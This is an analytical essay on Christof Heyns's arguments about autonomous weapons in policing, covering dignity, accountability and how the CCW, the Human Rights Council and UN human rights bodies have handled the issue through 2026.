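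The comparison with humans matters because police officers also make mistakes. In 2017 Heyns accepted that machines should be compared with humans in the same situation, though he wanted the machines scrutinized more closely. He was writing about war, where he expected machines to become able to follow the rules in more cases. Making the same case for policing would require testing machines and officers on the same encounters, and counting separately the harmless people each shot and the attackers each missed. Good results would answer much of the doubt about intentions in paragraph 85.

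### Dignity and responsibility

In 2013, Heyns objected to letting machines decide whom to kill, regardless of their accuracy. He put this more firmly in the 2017 article, holding that full autonomy would be wrong even if it saved many lives. He argued that a machine treats the person in front of it as an object to destroy, and that the person cannot appeal to its humanity. Humans sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, which a weapon set to use all the force the law allows will never do.

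Heyns's argument about the chance to appeal to a human is stronger in policing than in war, because people do surrender, plead and change their minds in front of an officer. A man shot by a distant sniper has no such chance. Heyns conceded that this is true of much modern warfare, and relied instead on the value of hoping for mercy. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, argued that suspects are as entitled to dignity as soldiers are, and that autonomous weapons are unlikely to respect their right to due process. Chengeta had helped Heyns write the 2013 report, so their agreement is not surprising.

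*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter from Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons may be able to follow the rules on hostilities. But it argues on grounds of dignity that only humans should make decisions involving complex and conflicting values.

If autonomous weapons halved the number of people whom police killed by mistake, a ban would protect some people's dignity but let other people die. Heyns was willing to accept that. Someone who judges weapons by their results would not be, and no test of the machines can settle the disagreement. The dignity argument is also weaker against less-lethal weapons. Heyns maintained in 2016 that the same principles apply whether or not the force is lethal, but much of his case concerns the power to end a life. A striker whom a machine wrongly pepper-sprays has been wronged, but it is less clear that the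 wrong is worse than if an officer had sprayed him.

Heyns raised the question of responsibility when he presented the report in October 2014, though paragraphs 83 to 86 do not mention it. He asked "who is responsible if things go wrong" if officers are less personally involved in using force (Common Dreams, 2014). Human Rights Watch tied this question to the right to a remedy, which obliges states to investigate serious violations and prosecute those responsible. The UN's Basic Principles hold police superiors to much the same test as military commanders, and applying it raises the same difficulty when the subordinate is a machine.

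The gap in responsibility is probably narrower in policing than in war. The victim will usually live in the country whose police used the weapon, and may be able to sue them there. Human rights law also makes the state responsible. Holding an individual responsible is harder, but sometimes possible. A prison governor who switches on an autonomous gun, knowing that it cannot tell a fleeing prisoner from an attacking one, acts recklessly, and many legal systems could punish him for a resulting death.

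Legislators could close the remaining gap in accountability by assigning responsibility in advance, but better engineering cannot. Heyns thought that people who keep meaningful control can be held to account even if they exercise it at the margins of the decision. He also saw a practical risk in dividing the blame among many people: "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

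## What did states and UN bodies do with the question?

States first disagreed over which UN body should deal with autonomous weapons. On 30 May 2013 Heyns presented his report on lethal autonomous robotics to the Human Rights Council, where several states said they would prefer to discuss the subject elsewhere. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as asking for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to take it up. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, names only Brazil and France as proposing the CCW specifically, and mentions others that wanted some kind of arms control forum.

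These states disagreed on what to do. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons. Brazil said robots should not make lethal decisions. The United Kingdom thought existing law was sufficient and, according to Article 36, was the only state to reject the moratorium Heyns had proposed. The CCW could suit supporters of a ban because it had banned a weapon in advance before, and opponents because its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The Human Rights Council can decide by majority vote.

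On 15 November 2013, the CCW's parties agreed to hold four days of informal talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and they tied the talks to the treaty's own aims.

### Why a treaty on weapons of war fits policing badly

The treaty's full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". Both tests come from the law of war. The parties extended the treaty to civil wars in 2001, but the amended first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. The treaty would not normally cover a police drone firing at demonstrators.

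A weapon can also pass both tests and still be unlawful for police to use. The sentry gun on the prison fence is not indiscriminate if it fires only at the person crossing the line, and its bullets injure no more than a rifle's. A ban in war also does not necessarily bind the police. Tear gas, for example, is banned as a method of warfare but allowed in law enforcement.

The CCW still has advantages. The states that develop these weapons send military and legal experts to its meetings, and a treaty that stopped manufacturers from making a weapon would keep it from police as well as soldiers. But that indirect protection depends on a ban on production, because rules that only limit how armies use the weapon would leave manufacturers free to sell it to police.

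### The Geneva meeting of May 2014

More than 80 governments attended the CCW's informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Heyns spoke on the third day, in a personal capacity rather than as Special Rapporteur. Wareham reports that Heyns urged delegates not to ignore human rights law and called it "equally important" to address the matter in bodies such as the Human Rights Council. He described meaningful human control as a useful concept to start from.

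In the discussion that followed, Mexico warned that states might use the weapons outside armed conflict, so human rights law had to be considered too. The United States held that humanitarian law was the relevant framework because it governs states' legal reviews of new weapons. The best-known rule on such reviews, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, weakens that argument because it requires states to check a new weapon against any other international law that applies to them, which can include human rights law. The British group takes its name from this article.

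Amnesty International (2014) raised the problem of policing most directly, asking on the opening day whether the CCW could "effectively address or contribute to addressing" the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement. It supported a prohibition that would include "less lethal" robots. For governments unwilling to support such a ban, it proposed extending Heyns's moratorium to less-lethal robots, because the injuries they cause could easily be fatal.

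In a longer written statement to the Human Rights Council on 30 May, Amnesty International (2014) used the term "autonomous weapons systems" to cover both lethal and non-lethal systems. It also wanted states, before deploying such a weapon, to prove "beyond reasonable doubt" that each specific use would be lawful. Heyns dropped the word "lethal" that August for much the same reason. He had taken part in an Amnesty event on lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in June, but he did not credit Amnesty with the change, and his April report had already used the broader term.

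The Council returned to the subject on 12 June, when Heyns presented that April report. *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014), by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organization, records that nine speakers addressed autonomous weapons. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organization of Islamic Conference wanted the Council to stay involved, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to leave the matter to disarmament forums. By Wareham's account, Brazil and Pakistan had both supported the move to the CCW a year earlier, so they evidently did not see that as a reason for the Council to stop.

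### Paragraphs 87 to 89

Heyns responds to this dispute in the final paragraphs of section IV. He had been working with both sides. Eight of the twelve meetings and talks he listed for March to July 2014 concerned autonomous weapons, and their hosts included the ICRC, the CCW and human rights groups.

In paragraph 87 Heyns asked which forums were appropriate but did not choose one. Machines might deliver force with increasing autonomy in war, where it would mostly be lethal, or in law enforcement, where the norm is minimum force. He therefore wanted human rights and disarmament bodies to engage with each other. In a footnote, he answered the objection that it was too early to act. The General Assembly had explicitly tasked the Human Rights Council with helping to prevent violations, so the Council did not need to wait for the weapons to come into use.

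Heyns's more practical recommendation, in paragraph 88, was that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights set up an expert group on the less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems that police and private security firms use. The group would focus on whether the weapons are lawful and how their use should be limited. The High Commissioner would then propose to the Human Rights Council how to fill any gaps in the rules. Heyns also wanted to involve other bodies, including the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which works on policing and criminal justice.

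In paragraph 89, Heyns said the international community "must adopt a comprehensive and coherent approach" covering war and law enforcement, international humanitarian law and human rights law, and lethal and less-lethal weapons. He said the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the Human Rights Council each had "a responsibility and a role to play".

Paragraph 88 assigns one official a specific task but sets no deadline. Paragraph 89 is weaker, despite the word "must", because it puts nobody in charge of the coherent approach. If the CCW dealt only with war and influential Council members deferred to it, both bodies could claim to be doing their part without either writing a rule for police.

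The requests in the two paragraphs are also more limited than those Heyns had made a few months earlier. According to Reaching Critical Will, his April report repeated the call for national moratoria on autonomous weapons and applied it to law enforcement. Section IV contains no such call.

Heyns presented the August report on 22 October 2014 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian and cultural questions. ICLA's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), a UN press release republished by his institute in Pretoria, quotes him saying that an armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people who need it. His objection therefore covered remote-controlled machines too, although he thought autonomy made the problem worse.

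The publicity was firmer than the report. According to the press release, the report held that rights and dignity weigh against handing police work to machines if the police lose meaningful control. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* went further, reporting that these rights outweigh the advantages of outsourcing police work to machines. Section IV of the report never mentions meaningful control and leaves open whether the weapons are lawful.

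That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 69/182 on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions by 122 votes to none, with 66 abstentions. The vote is a poor measure of support for paragraphs 88 and 89, because the Assembly passes a resolution under this title every two years and most of the text concerns unlawful killings in general.

### What the human rights bodies wrote

Heyns himself made the clearest early statement. In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, published a joint report on how states should manage assemblies (A/HRC/31/66). They recommended that autonomous weapons systems "that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", that police use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution, and that officers remain personally in control of the release of force. This turned the open question of 2014 into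 a call for a ban, at least for the policing of assemblies. Like other rapporteurs' reports, the 2016 report is not binding on states.

The Human Rights Committee has more authority. Its 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states. The Committee's general comments explain what the treaty requires. These comments are not binding, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight".

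In General Comment 36 on the right to life (2018), the Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not develop them or put them into operation, "either in times of war or in times of peace", unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The phrase "times of peace" means the rule also covers policing. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, as Heyns had done in 2013. He was a member of the Committee by then, but others led the drafting, so the resemblance does not prove that the idea came from him.

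Under the same comment, states should subject ordinary less-lethal weapons to "strict independent testing" and monitor their effect on the right to life. Heyns had proposed an independent testing panel in 2014, although others were also asking for better tests.

His influence is much easier to show in General Comment 37 on peaceful assembly (2020), because he was the Committee's rapporteur for it and led the drafting. The Committee wrote that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly", with no exception for machines that perform well. The prohibition does not cover prisons, borders or arrests, and the comment describes the weapons as ones that can use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention. A machine designed to fire pepper balls could arguably fall outside that description. Heyns had warned in 2014 that the word "lethal"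 would exclude such cases, yet the comment uses it. The general rules on necessary and proportionate force would still apply to such a machine.

The closest match to paragraph 88 is the UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020), which the Geneva Academy and Heyns's university helped draft. It mainly covers equipment police already have, including batons, chemical irritants, electric-shock weapons, projectiles and water cannon. It advises that weapons firing several projectiles at once are inaccurate and generally cannot meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, which would count against the rubber scattershot used in Switzerland. The guidance is advice to states, and police forces can ignore it unless national law requires them to follow it.

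Heyns had also wanted the expert group to examine private security. He addressed private guards' use of force in his final report to the General Assembly, in 2016 (A/71/372).

### Human rights in the General Assembly talks

The General Assembly is a possible alternative forum, because its discussions can go beyond armed conflict and no single state can veto its resolutions. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, but they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

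Two weeks beforehand, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which examines autonomous weapons under human rights law in both war and law enforcement. Besides the rights to life, dignity and a remedy, it covers peaceful assembly, privacy and freedom from discrimination. These last three rights matter more for police than for armies, because police might use such a weapon on a demonstration, and it might choose targets using surveillance data or software that makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would apply in both war and law enforcement.

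### What the CCW draft covers

The detailed drafting stayed in the CCW. In 2023 its parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced a draft known as the rolling text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign for a treaty, records that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states took that view.

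The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention police or law enforcement, but its definition would fit many police machines. It covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, even if the system can also be used without killing anyone. This partly answers Heyns's objection to the word "lethal", though the word remains in the name LAWS.

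The difficulty is in the rules that follow, which prohibit systems that states cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law and hold every use of other systems to that law's standards. One measure would restrict the weapons to "military objects", which makes no sense for a prison fence or a street protest. A phrase in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, would also confine the definition to the CCW's scope.

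The draft leaves room for human rights law in one place. It calls for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), and "in particular" implies that other law counts too. This could matter where an army does police work during an armed conflict, for instance at a checkpoint in occupied territory, but it would not create a rule for a city police force in peacetime.

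Two disputes in 2026 could affect police indirectly. One was over weapons that target people. Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) reports that some observers asked the chair in January for an explicit ban on them. The ICRC repeated the request in August. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed forbidding states to develop or use systems triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. One of its reasons was that such weapons, once developed, might spread to law enforcement, where using them would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law. A ban on developing them might keep them from police even if the treaty didn't mention policing. The draft the ICRC was commenting on contained no such ban.

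The other dispute was over manufacture. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons they could not use in compliance with humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair removed the corresponding paragraph. He explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while a softer word might weaken existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The paragraph would have stopped only some weapons from reaching police, because many that would be unlawful in policing could still comply with humanitarian law.

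At the experts' final session on 4 September, the chair explained that the definition depended on what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition just by calling its machine a policing product, although the definition's rules would still be rules for war. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human control created no standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

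AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 parties accepted the experts' text. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a Stop Killer Robots event on the session's first day titled "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", which suggests what the campaign thought was missing.

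In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Early on Saturday 21 November, they "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties chose "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

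Thoni expected the process to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. Police use would fall outside the main task under that description.

It is hard to identify a group of states pressing to change this. Mexico raised the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict in 2014. Reaching Critical Will lists it with Brazil, Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Sierra Leone and South Africa as having noted the relevance of human rights law at that year's CCW meeting. Noting that relevance falls short of proposing a rule for police. When the chair asked for reactions to his revised draft on 3 September 2026, none of the first ten delegations to speak mentioned policing, although they included Austria, Brazil and Switzerland, which all wanted a stronger text.
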